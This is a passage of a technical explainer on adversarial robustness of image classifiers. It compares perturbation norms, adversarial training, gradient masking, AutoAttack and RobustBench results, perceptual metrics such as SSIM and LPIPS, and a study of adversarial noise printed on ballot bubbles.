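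The norms also can't be ranked by success rate, because the rate rises with the budget. In one of Croce and Hein's tests, a CIFAR-10 model classified 92.8% of unaltered images correctly, 42.6% under attack at an infinity-norm budget of 4/255 and 6.4% at 8/255. With a large enough budget, the success rate can reach 100%. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which defeats every classifier.

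On CIFAR-10, a perfect attacker succeeds equally often under an infinity-norm limit of 8/255 and under some 2-norm limit between 0.031 and 1.74. The inequality between the norms gives only this range, so finding the matching limit for a particular model requires measurement.

### The same models under both norms

Maini and colleagues trained separate networks on infinity-norm and 2-norm attacks, then attacked each network under both norms. They ran several attacks per norm on the first 1,000 test images and counted an image as correct only if every attack failed on it. The infinity-norm budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and the 2-norm budget was 2.0 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The table also includes results for undefended networks. Those for MNIST are from Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh's 2019 work, as reproduced by Maini and colleagues. Those for CIFAR-10 are from Croce and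 colleagues, with an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 and a 2-norm budget of 0.5.

| Network | Accuracy under infinity-norm attacks | Accuracy under 2-norm attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on infinity-norm attacks | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on 2-norm attacks | 28.3% | 61.6% |
| MNIST, undefended | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| MNIST, trained on infinity-norm attacks | 90.3% | 13.6% |
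| MNIST, trained on 2-norm attacks | 0.4% | 69.2% |

Both budgets are large enough for the attacks to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, so that network can't be used to compare them. The infinity-norm attacks succeeded more often on both defended networks, even the one trained on infinity-norm attacks.

The gap depends heavily on training. It is 6.6 points for one network and 33.3 for the other. A 2-norm budget slightly above 0.5 would probably match the infinity-norm attacks against the first network, but it would have to be much larger to match them against the second. So no single 2-norm budget is equivalent to a given infinity-norm budget for every network, even on one dataset.

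An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so for a gradient with normally distributed entries, the infinity-norm budget of 0.3 gives more than three times the linear gain of the 2-norm budget of 2.0. Consistent with this, infinity-norm attacks succeeded more often than 2-norm attacks against both the undefended network and the one trained on 2-norm attacks. The network trained on infinity-norm attacks showed the opposite pattern, resisting infinity-norm attacks on nine images in ten but 2-norm attacks on only about one in seven.

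### The MNIST network that seemed to resist 2-norm attacks

When Mądry and colleagues first tested such a network, they reached the opposite conclusion, that training under one norm seemed to have given protection under another. They had trained the network only on infinity-norm attacks with a budget of 0.3, and then ran PGD under the 2-norm. It kept what they called "quite good accuracy" even at a 2-norm budget of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from fully black to fully white. They thought that changes of this size could confuse even a person.

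The result depended on the attack. According to Maini and colleagues, Schott and colleagues and Tramèr and Boneh both observed in 2019 that networks trained this way are weak against decision-based attacks in other norms. These attacks use only the label the model returns, not its gradient or class scores. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The Pointwise Attack starts the same way, but restores the original pixel values one at a time wherever the image stays misclassified.

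Maini and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on their own MNIST networks. These are the accuracies at a 2-norm budget of 2.0:

| 2-norm attack | Uses gradients | Network trained on infinity-norm attacks | Network trained on 2-norm attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Yes | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| PGD from Foolbox | Yes | 88.9% | 77.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | Yes | 79.6% | 74.5% |
| Maini and colleagues' PGD | Yes | 68.8% | 69.2% |
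| Pointwise Attack | No | 40.6% | 95.1% |
| Boundary Attack | No | 18.2% | 81.4% |
| Worst case over all attacks | | 13.6% | 69.2% |

Under PGD alone, both networks appear about 69% robust. That figure remains valid for the network trained on 2-norm attacks, where attacks without gradients succeed less often than PGD, as expected, because they have less information. Against the other network, they succeed far more often than PGD, so PGD missed most of the images that an attacker could have changed successfully.

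In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, training on infinity-norm attacks gave no protection against 2-norm attacks at the same budget. The network trained this way classified 12.1% of the attacked images correctly, and the undefended network 12.4%.

The cause seems to lie in the first layer of these networks, whose filters are small grids of weights that slide across the image. Maini and colleagues found that many filters in the network trained on infinity-norm attacks had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter reads one pixel value, and the next operation sets the filter's output to zero unless that value exceeds a threshold. Networks trained under the 2-norm or the 1-norm did not develop these filters.

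Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a change of 0.3 cannot move them across 0.5, so the filter removes the whole perturbation. This defence works very well under the infinity-norm limit, but a 2-norm budget of 2.0 lets the attacker raise 11 pixels by 0.6 each, enough to take them all past the threshold. Small changes to a black pixel don't alter the filter's output, so the gradient there is zero and PGD has trouble finding this attack. An attack that tries large changes and uses only the predicted label doesn't have this problem.

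Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the model is still vulnerable but its gradient no longer points towards the vulnerability. The evidence that threshold filters cause it is a correlation across networks, which fits the mechanism but does not prove it. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 show little sign of the problem. On the CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained against infinity-norm attacks, 2-norm PGD reduced accuracy to 59.0%, the Boundary Attack to 65.5%, and all 2-norm attacks together to 57.3%. Photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, so a simple threshold would remove useful detail along with the perturbation.

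### Training against several norms at once

Training a model against attacks under one norm may not protect it against attacks under another, so a developer can train it on several. The goal is then to resist every perturbation allowed under any of the chosen norms, and the model succeeds on an image only if all the attacks fail. Its robust accuracy against this union of perturbations cannot exceed its lowest robust accuracy under any single norm.

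Tramèr and Boneh studied two simple methods. For each training image, a program runs PGD once under each norm. It then trains either on the perturbation with the highest loss or on all of them. Maini and colleagues objected that each of these PGD runs stays within its own allowed set and ignores what the other norms would permit. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, chooses between the norms at every step:

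1. From the current perturbation, take one infinity-norm step, one 2-norm step and one 1-norm step, and project each result onto its own allowed set.
2. Compute the loss for all three results.
3. Keep the one with the highest loss and continue from there.

A perturbation can therefore grow under one norm for a while and then switch to another. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for the infinity norm, 2-norm and 1-norm:

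| Training | No attack | Infinity norm | 2-norm | 1-norm | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| 2-norm only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Highest loss of three PGD runs | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three PGD runs | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

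Compared with training on the infinity norm alone, multi steepest descent lowered accuracy by 2.7 points under that norm but raised it by 7 points under the 2-norm and 37 under the 1-norm. The network's accuracy against the union is one point below its accuracy under the infinity norm, so it correctly classified nearly every image under the other attacks that it had classified correctly under the infinity-norm attacks. At these budgets, infinity-norm attacks limit this network's robustness, while 1-norm attacks limit that of the network trained on the infinity norm alone.

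On MNIST, the same method reached 58.4% robust accuracy against the union, while the two simpler methods reached 42.1% and 34.9%. It was also easier to tune, since about 40% of its settings gave more than 50% robust accuracy, while training on the highest loss exceeded 40% robust accuracy in only a tenth of the settings. The gradient-free attack in the test caused most failures of the simpler methods, and nearly all the networks exceeded 50% when Maini and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks.

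Schott and colleagues had instead built an MNIST classifier that uses a separate generative model for each digit. Maini and colleagues quote accuracies of 80% under 2-norm attacks and 8% under infinity-norm attacks for one version, and 39% and 77% for another. Those tests used a smaller 2-norm budget of 1.5 and no restarts, so they probably overstate the classifier's robustness.

### AutoAttack

The MNIST case suggests testing every model with several different attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with Auto-PGD, turns this into a fixed procedure that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

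- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** looks for any wrong label.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted loss** tries each of nine wrong classes in turn, choosing those to which the model gives the highest scores.
- **FAB** also tries nine target classes, but looks for the smallest successful perturbation. An image counts as misclassified if that perturbation fits the budget.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes, reads the class scores and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

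The first three take 100 steps per run, and all settings stay the same for every model, dataset and norm.

The second attack uses a variant of Croce and Hein's ratio-based loss, the difference of logits ratio ("logits" are the model's raw class scores). For a correctly classified image, let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the three highest scores in order. The loss is then

−(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃).

With scores of 10, 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all scores by ten changes neither the labels nor the loss, but the probability of the true class rises from 0.95 to within 10⁻¹³ of 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost disappears. The targeted version of the loss replaces z₂ in the numerator with the target class's score and adjusts the denominator.

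Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts.

All 13 large drops were on models built to resist infinity-norm attacks. Among the six models built for the 2-norm, the largest drop was 6.8 points. The inflated figures came mostly from unusual defences, and researchers had proposed far more of those for the infinity norm, so this difference doesn't show that infinity-norm robustness is harder to measure.

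None of the four attacks was reliable on its own. On the model where each did worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did, Square Attack 70 points, FAB 59 and Auto-PGD with the targeted loss just under 12. Square Attack was usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10 but the strongest on MNIST. On the released MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, with an infinity-norm budget of 0.3, it lowered accuracy to 88.6%, while both versions of Auto-PGD lowered it only to 90.6%. So that network's gradients are a slightly unreliable guide for attacks, even under the norm used to train it.

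### The current rankings

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The table below shows the leading results on three of its lists. The infinity-norm CIFAR-10 figures are from April 2026, and the others are from March 2025. The last column gives the share of correctly classified images on which the attacks succeeded.

| Dataset and budget | No attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
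| CIFAR-10, infinity norm, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 11% |
| ImageNet, infinity norm, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24% |

Undefended networks have 0% robust accuracy on all three lists. On the infinity-norm list, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 ranks 79th, with 44.04%. The leading network is much larger, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. None of the list's 98 defended models is from after 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting.

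The two March 2025 CIFAR-10 lists from Croce and colleagues allow a nearly controlled comparison, because they include 14 pairs of models that share a training method and an architecture but differ in the norm they trained for. The 2-norm model has the higher robust accuracy in every pair, by 14 to 25 points. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023), the source of one pair, reports 70.69% at an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 and 84.86% at a 2-norm budget of 128/255, or about 0.5. Each model faces the norm it trained for, so the gaps measure how much harder the infinity-norm budget is to defend against. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, which showed that the 8/255 budget gives an attacker more room.

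Training under the 2-norm may also help more against ordinary image damage, such as noise and blur. On a corrupted copy of CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues list 88.2% accuracy for a network trained under the 2-norm, 82.8% for a version of the same network trained under the infinity norm, and 73.5% for an undefended network. But the 2-norm version was also 3.5 points more accurate on clean images, which accounts for much of its lead. Neither kind of training helps against every kind of damage. In a small test with heavy fog, three networks trained under the infinity norm scored between 22% and 39%, while the undefended one scored 74%.

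AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds, so RobustBench also records better attacks when researchers find them. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the infinity-norm list, but an attack adapted to that operation lowered the figure to 73.10%. The score of a network based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused adversarial images made on a related model.

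Only four of the 98 defended models have a best-known accuracy more than one percentage point below AutoAttack's figure. That is reassuring, but it is partly a result of which defences Croce and colleagues accept. They require defences to have generally non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and not run their own optimisation for each image, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. AutoAttack's figure can be far off for defences outside these rules, as it was for the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence.

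### Does PGD stand for every attack that uses gradients?

Mądry and colleagues had hoped that one attack would be enough. They argued that robustness against PGD implies robustness against every attack that relies on gradients, which they called first-order attacks. The argument has three premises:

1. PGD reaches peaks of nearly the same loss wherever it starts.
2. Other methods that follow gradients will therefore not find much higher peaks.
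3. Practical attackers depend on gradients, as does almost all optimisation in machine learning.

The evidence for the first premise was the 100,000 restarts described earlier. The result was more surprising because pairs of peaks were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set and lay in almost perpendicular directions. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point.

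The second premise is a conjecture. Mądry and colleagues compared it to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power. Similarly, a much higher peak does little harm if attackers can't find it. To support the conjecture, they attacked their PGD-trained networks in other ways. On CIFAR-10, PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss left 46.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% under ordinary 20-step PGD.

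This evidence is limited because all the restarts share one gradient, one step rule and one loss. If any of these works poorly on a model, all the runs can fail and still end with similar losses. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD left 89.5% of images correctly classified when it used cross-entropy, but none when it used the targeted loss.

Step size also affects how high a loss PGD reaches. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, including on the networks from Mądry and colleagues. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below what Auto-PGD could reach. A plateau can therefore come from the attack's settings as well as from the shape of the loss.

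Peaks with similar cross-entropy can also differ in the label the model predicts. Suppose a model gives the true class a probability of 0.40 at two peaks, so the cross-entropy is 0.92 at both. At the first peak, two wrong classes have 0.30 each, and the model is still right. At the second, one wrong class has 0.45, and the model is wrong. Targeted attacks search for the second kind of peak by concentrating on one wrong class at a time. On one CIFAR-10 model, switching Auto-PGD from an untargeted to a targeted loss lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%, although the targeted attack also had more runs (nine instead of five).

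The third premise has fared worst. Mądry and colleagues expected attackers with less information to be weaker, and they generally are. But the Boundary Attack, which sees only labels, defeated MNIST networks that 2-norm PGD could not. The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it means the conjecture can't guarantee security in practice, because an attacker who has the gradient can still choose an attack that doesn't use it. Croce and Hein found a similar case under the infinity norm. One CIFAR-10 defence, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, retained 32.3% accuracy under the better version of Auto-PGD but 20.4% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. RobustBench now lists the defence's accuracy under the strongest known attacks as 7.4%, largely because of 30 restarts of Square Attack.

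The conjecture has held up much better for ordinary adversarial training tested under the same norm. As of April 2026, the strongest known attack on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released had brought its accuracy less than two percentage points below their 20-step PGD result from 2017.

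## How visible the changes are

Researchers want to allow only changes that people would overlook, and they limit the norm of the perturbation as a proxy for visibility because it is easy to compute. But whether anyone notices a perturbation also depends on its pattern and on what the image shows at that spot, and the norm measures neither.

### What each limit does to an image

An infinity-norm attack changes almost the whole image slightly. Sign steps push most pixel values to the limit, a change of either +ε or −ε. Two equal neighbouring values can move in opposite directions and end up 2ε apart, which is 16 levels for a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The three colour values of a pixel also move separately. In a plain grey area at (128, 128, 128), one pixel may become (136, 120, 136), which is slightly purple, and the next (120, 136, 120), which is slightly green. The result resembles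 the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. It shows most in smooth areas such as a clear sky or a painted wall, while grass or fur tends to hide it.

A 2-norm attack changes most values less than an infinity-norm attack does, and a few values more, because its steps are largest where the gradient is largest. Araujo and colleagues found that the largest change was more than twice as large under the 2-norm as under the infinity norm, even though the 2-norm perturbations were smaller overall. A viewer may therefore see almost no grain over most of the picture, but a blotch or some odd pixels in one place. Those pixels stand out in a smooth part of the image and are easy to miss in a busy one, but the attack does not direct changes towards the busy parts.

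Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) write in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* that 1-norm attacks are strong but leave scattered abnormal pixels that people spot easily, while 2-norm attacks produce images that look identical to the originals but fool the model much less often. They suggest that this trade-off is why the infinity norm became the default.

Tran and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this description. One model trained to resist attacks classified 70.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, 65.0% under AutoAttack with the 2-norm and 37.9% with the infinity norm. But much of the contrast comes from the budgets. For ImageNet, they halved their CIFAR-10 budgets, which made the 2-norm budget 0.25. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that is a change of about a sixth of a level per value, so unsurprisingly the images looked unchanged and the attack was weak. The results compare the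 norms at customary budgets, and a larger 2-norm budget would have made the attack stronger and easier to see.

### What people are sensitive to

The same noise can be obvious on a wall and invisible on grass because existing detail in an area raises the contrast that a viewer needs to notice anything added there, an effect called masking. Visibility also depends on the scale of the pattern, measured in cycles per degree, the number of light–dark pairs in one degree of the visual field. People are most sensitive to patterns of a few cycles per degree, where they can detect contrasts below 1%, and far less sensitive to much finer ones. They also notice fine variations in colour less than those in brightness, which is why JPEG compression often stores colour at a lower resolution.

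How visible a perturbation is depends partly on how large the image appears. On a monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 cm, one degree of the visual field covers about 40 pixels. Noise that alternates from one pixel to the next then has about 20 cycles per degree, which is hard to see. People usually enlarge CIFAR-10 images because they are so small. At ten times the original width, the same noise has only 2 cycles per degree, close to the range where the eye is most sensitive. Real perturbations mix coarse and fine patterns, but enlargement makes all of them coarser. A perturbation with a limit of 8/255 can therefore be conspicuous on an enlarged thumbnail and faint on a photograph at full resolution.

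A norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, so rearranging the entries of a perturbation or reversing some of their signs leaves it the same. Suppose an attacker raises every pixel value by 8 levels. The picture becomes slightly brighter, and few people would notice without the original beside it. If the attacker instead raises a random half of the values by 8 and lowers the rest by 8, the picture becomes grainy. Both perturbations have the same infinity norm and the same 2-norm, so switching between these norms would not capture the difference in visibility.

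### When viewers look for changes

The most direct evidence comes from asking people. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested the visibility of an infinity-norm attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They showed participants 50 images in random order, 25 attacked and 25 unaltered, and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean. The table gives averages over ten groups of participants:

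| Infinity-norm budget | Attacked images labelled perturbed | Unaltered images labelled clean |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the attacked images went undetected at the larger budget, 16/255, even though the participants knew what to look for. However, the participants were very cautious about calling an image perturbed. They labelled only about 11 of the 50 images as perturbed, when 25 were, and they almost never mislabelled a clean one. People more willing to call an image perturbed would have caught more of the attacked ones but also raised more false alarms.

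Averaging the two columns gives a fairer measure, because guessing would score 50% however cautious the viewer was. Viewers were right 70% of the time at 16/255 and about 60% at 8/255. Halving the budget made the attack much harder to detect, but viewers still did better than chance.

A second test compared four attack methods, all with an infinity-norm budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each method. All 40 were perturbed, but Zhao and colleagues told the participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. The participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from Zhao and colleagues' own method and 30% from its predecessor.

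These percentages have to average 50%, so they rank the methods but don't show how many images a viewer would detect in ordinary use. The ranking still matters because viewers picked one method almost three times as often as another, even though all four obeyed the same limit on each pixel value. The difference between the last two methods is too small to mean anything, since the results varied by 8 to 10 points between participants.

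### How SSIM and LPIPS score an image

Studies with viewers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use perceptual metrics instead, which compute a score for how different two images look. The two most common are the structural similarity index (SSIM) and learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). An article by appliedAI, a German AI organisation, explains both and tests whether LPIPS is reliable on adversarial images.

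SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure. For a patch of the original image, let m be the average pixel value and s the standard deviation. Let m′ and s′ be the same quantities for the changed patch, and let c be the covariance of the two, which is high when they are light and dark in the same places. Then

SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(m² + m′² + C₁)(s² + s′² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers close to zero. Programs usually compute this for many small patches and average the results. Identical images score 1, and lower scores mean less similarity.

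Unlike a norm, SSIM takes the original image into account. Consider patches with an average value of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, and use the customary constants, 0.0001 and 0.0009. The table compares brightening with random noise that is unrelated to the content of the patch:

| Change to every value | Flat patch | Slight texture (s = 0.05) | Strong texture (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by 8/255 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
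| Raise or lower by 8/255 at random | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Raise or lower by 16/255 at random | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The first two rows have the same infinity norm and the same 2-norm. SSIM barely falls for the brightening. For the noise, it falls sharply in the flat patch but only slightly in the textured one, which agrees with masking, at least in direction. SSIM does not measure detection, so these scores do not show that people see the noise ten times as well in a flat patch as in a textured one.

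LPIPS compares two images by feeding both through a neural network trained to classify images. It collects the network's internal signals from several layers and computes the squared distance between the two sets, giving some signals more weight than others. It averages this distance over positions in the image, then adds up the averages from each layer. A score of 0 means the signals are identical for both images, and higher scores mean a larger difference.

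The weights are tuned so that the score agrees with human judgements as often as possible. Viewers see an original image with two distorted versions and choose the one that looks closer to the original. On comparisons not used for tuning, LPIPS agreed with people more often than SSIM or the 2-norm did.

The weakness of LPIPS is that an attack designed to confuse one neural network may also confuse the network inside LPIPS. To test this, appliedAI ran PGD against the VGG-16 classifier with an infinity-norm budget of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. They then added perturbations computed for some images to other images, which produces the same kind of noise without the adversarial effect. The perturbations fooled the classifier on 99% of images when added to the images they were computed for, and on 7.2% when swapped.

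With VGG-16 as its internal network, LPIPS rated the real adversarial examples as clearly further from the originals than the other group, although the two groups should have had similar scores if LPIPS measured only appearance. The scores in one group would have to shift by 0.181 on average to match those in the other. With AlexNet as the internal network, the gap was only 0.005.

Choosing a different network for LPIPS removes most of the distortion for infinity-norm PGD, but this failed for attacks limited by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across the image. appliedAI concludes that LPIPS cannot fairly compare those attacks with others and that surveys of people are still necessary. appliedAI did not test 2-norm attacks, so it remains unclear whether LPIPS can fairly compare them with infinity-norm attacks.

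The metrics can also disagree. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) edits photographs to remove clues about where they were taken. Its edits scored 0.92 on SSIM and 0.11 on LPIPS, while random noise scored 0.96 and 0.14. The noisy images are closer to the originals by SSIM, but the edited ones are closer by LPIPS, so the ranking can depend on which score a paper reports.

### Scores at common infinity-norm budgets

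Two recent papers report both scores for infinity-norm attacks. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a collection of attacked images for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures. They attacked 24,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels, a fifth of them real and the rest from four image generators, at three budgets each. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used PGD to change how confident a model appears without changing its answer. For comparison, they also scored two harmless operations, saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and cropping it by two pixels before resizing it.

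| Change | LPIPS (0 = identical) | SSIM (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on image detectors, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Attack on image detectors, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Attack on image detectors, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Attack on vision-language models, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Light JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

LPIPS scores vary widely around the average, so a budget of 8/255 does not keep every image close to its original by this measure. In RAID, the standard deviation at 8/255 was 0.07, nearly as large as the average. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests, the average was between 0.05 and 0.08 for every combination of model and dataset, but the worst image scored 0.385, about the average for RAID images at four times the budget.

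Neither paper calls its changes invisible. Eddoubi and colleagues argue that LPIPS and SSIM measure distance between images, so a low score shows that the measured distortion is low but not that the change is too small for people to see. They describe the perturbations at 16/255 and 32/255 as clearly measurable changes to the structure of the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues avoid the claim because the perturbation is visible on close inspection in a minority of their attacked images.

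The comparison with cropping can be misleading. The attack and the crop have similar LPIPS scores, but the crop's SSIM score is much worse because resizing shifts detail slightly and the pixels no longer line up. A person who sees only the cropped picture can't tell that two pixels are missing at the edge, whereas grain in a smooth sky can reveal an attack even without the original. JPEG compression is probably a more useful reference because it also adds small errors across the image. Measured by LPIPS, the attack changed the image about eleven times as much as compression did.

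### Ballots with noise that experts judged undetectable

These scores and the viewer study cover only infinity-norm attacks. A fair comparison of the norms would require finding budgets that are equally hard to notice and then measuring how well the attacks work at those budgets. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*.

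Researchers studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. In their scenario, an attacker who controls a ballot printer adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the classifier counts them as filled. None of the classifiers was in use in US elections. Each image was a 40 × 50 pixel greyscale picture of one bubble.

The main tests used four classifiers, which ranged from a linear support vector machine with 2,001 parameters to CaiT, a transformer with 57 million. The other two were the convolutional networks ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Kamal and colleagues attacked them with Auto-PGD under the infinity norm, the 2-norm and the 1-norm, and with three sparse attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels. They tried six budgets for each attack. For each combination of classifier, attack and budget, they printed 1,000 images on a laser printer and scanned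 the prints, for a total of 144,000.

Six US election-security experts then looked at printed examples for each classifier and chose a level of noise they considered undetectable. For each attack, Kamal and colleagues used the budget the experts chose most often across all four classifiers. The budgets were 16/255 for the infinity norm, 2 for the 2-norm and 20 for the 1-norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Two of the sparse attacks could change only one pixel, and the third could change 20 pixels by up to 64/255 each.

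The 2-norm budget the experts chose is much larger, relative to their infinity-norm budget, than the usual 2-norm budget on CIFAR-10. With the experts' budgets and a normally distributed gradient, the infinity-norm attack's linear gain would be only about 1.1 times the 2-norm attack's, compared with 2.8 times at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. If the experts' choices are a good guide to visibility, the usual 2-norm budget on CIFAR-10 limits visible changes more tightly than the infinity-norm budget does, and part of the infinity norm's advantage there would come from how the budgets are conventionally set.

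The next table gives accuracy at the adopted budgets, first on the digital images and then on the printed and scanned ones. Half of the bubbles were blank and half were filled. An accuracy of 50% usually means the attack fooled the classifier on every blank bubble and none of the filled ones.

| Classifier | Infinity norm, 16/255 | 2-norm, 2 | 1-norm, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0%, then 58.3% | 50.0%, then 55.2% | 50.0%, then 60.3% |
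| VGG-16 | 0.0%, then 100% | 0.0%, then 94.6% | 50.0%, then 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0%, then 100% | 0.0%, then 98.9% | 0.0%, then 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0%, then 54.0% | 49.8%, then 50.3% | 49.9%, then 50.1% |

On the digital images, the infinity-norm and 2-norm attacks were equally strong to within a fraction of a percentage point, partly because both had pushed accuracy down to a floor of 0% or 50%. Kamal and colleagues also trained versions of the classifiers on only blank and filled bubbles, without ambiguous marks such as ticks and crosses. Of these, ResNet-20 stayed above this floor, with an accuracy of 21.9% under the infinity-norm attack and 26.0% under the 2-norm attack. The experts judged printed images, though, so the same budgets may not be equally visible on a screen.

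Printing undid many of the attacks. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 misclassified every digital image attacked under the infinity norm, but classified all of them correctly once they were printed. After printing, the 2-norm attack did slightly better than the infinity-norm attack on all four classifiers, and the sparse attacks hardly worked. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the 1-norm attack was the most effective in print against three of the classifiers, and the 2-norm attack was the most effective against the SVM.

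That conclusion is too strong for ResNet-20. Its accuracy on printed bubbles fell only from 97.6% without an attack to 97.1% under the 1-norm attack, so no attack really worked. On CaiT, the 1-norm and 2-norm attacks were only 0.2 points apart. The 1-norm attack had a clear lead only on VGG-16.

Using one budget for all four classifiers is also a problem. For the infinity norm, every expert chose 4/255 or 8/255 for attacks on CaiT, while most chose 16/255 or 32/255 for the other three. The adopted budget of 16/255 was at least twice what any expert had accepted for CaiT. Noise within the same limit, on the same kind of bubble, was evidently much easier to see when the attack targeted CaiT, possibly because CaiT reads the image in blocks of 5 × 5 pixels, which may give the noise a coarser pattern.

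The adopted budgets also differed in how strict they were. Six experts each chose a budget for four classifiers, giving 24 choices per norm. They chose a smaller budget than the adopted one 13 times for the 1-norm, 9 times for the infinity norm and 3 times for the 2-norm. If each choice marks the most noise that an expert would tolerate, the 1-norm attack was allowed to be the most noticeable of the three, and the 2-norm attack did well despite having the strictest limit.

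Kamal and colleagues report both the individual choices and the printed accuracy at every budget, so a closer match is possible. The next table uses the experts' most common choice for each classifier, with the budget in brackets, and gives both choices where two tied.

| Classifier | Infinity norm | 2-norm | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 58.3% (16/255) | 50.0% (3) | 60.3% (20) |
| VGG-16 | 96.0% (32/255) | 94.6% (2) | 94.4% (8) |
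| ResNet-20 | 100% (16/255) | 98.9% (2) | 97.1% (20) |
| CaiT | 99.9% (4/255) or 97.0% (8/255) | 81.3% (1) or 50.0% (3) | 74.6% (4) |

The 1-norm attack no longer leads on VGG-16. The infinity-norm attack, which had seemed to work well against CaiT, now barely affects it, while the 2-norm attack still causes many errors. On these printed bubbles, the 2-norm attack was at least as strong as the infinity-norm attack at a similar level of visibility, and much stronger against CaiT.

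However, each entry is based on only six opinions, which varied. For the 2-norm attack on the SVM, the experts chose budgets from 1 to 5. One expert chose a 2-norm budget of 4 for all four classifiers, although Kamal and colleagues had printed no examples at that level. The experts picked a level instead of trying to tell altered bubbles from unaltered ones, so the study has no detection rate to compare with the 42% and 27.4% from the viewer study.

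The result may not carry over to photographs. A blank bubble is mostly white paper, which has almost no texture to hide noise, and a white pixel can only become darker. All the images also went through one printer, one scanner, and then a neural network that Kamal and colleagues had trained to remove printing noise. That network may have removed faint, evenly spread perturbations more thoroughly than stronger local ones, which would put infinity-norm attacks at a disadvantage.

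Kamal and colleagues compared each digital perturbation with its printed version using three measures of similarity, including SSIM. None correlated strongly with how well the attacks worked. One of the one-pixel attacks had the best SSIM score but caused no errors in print.

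## Whether a small infinity norm keeps an image the same

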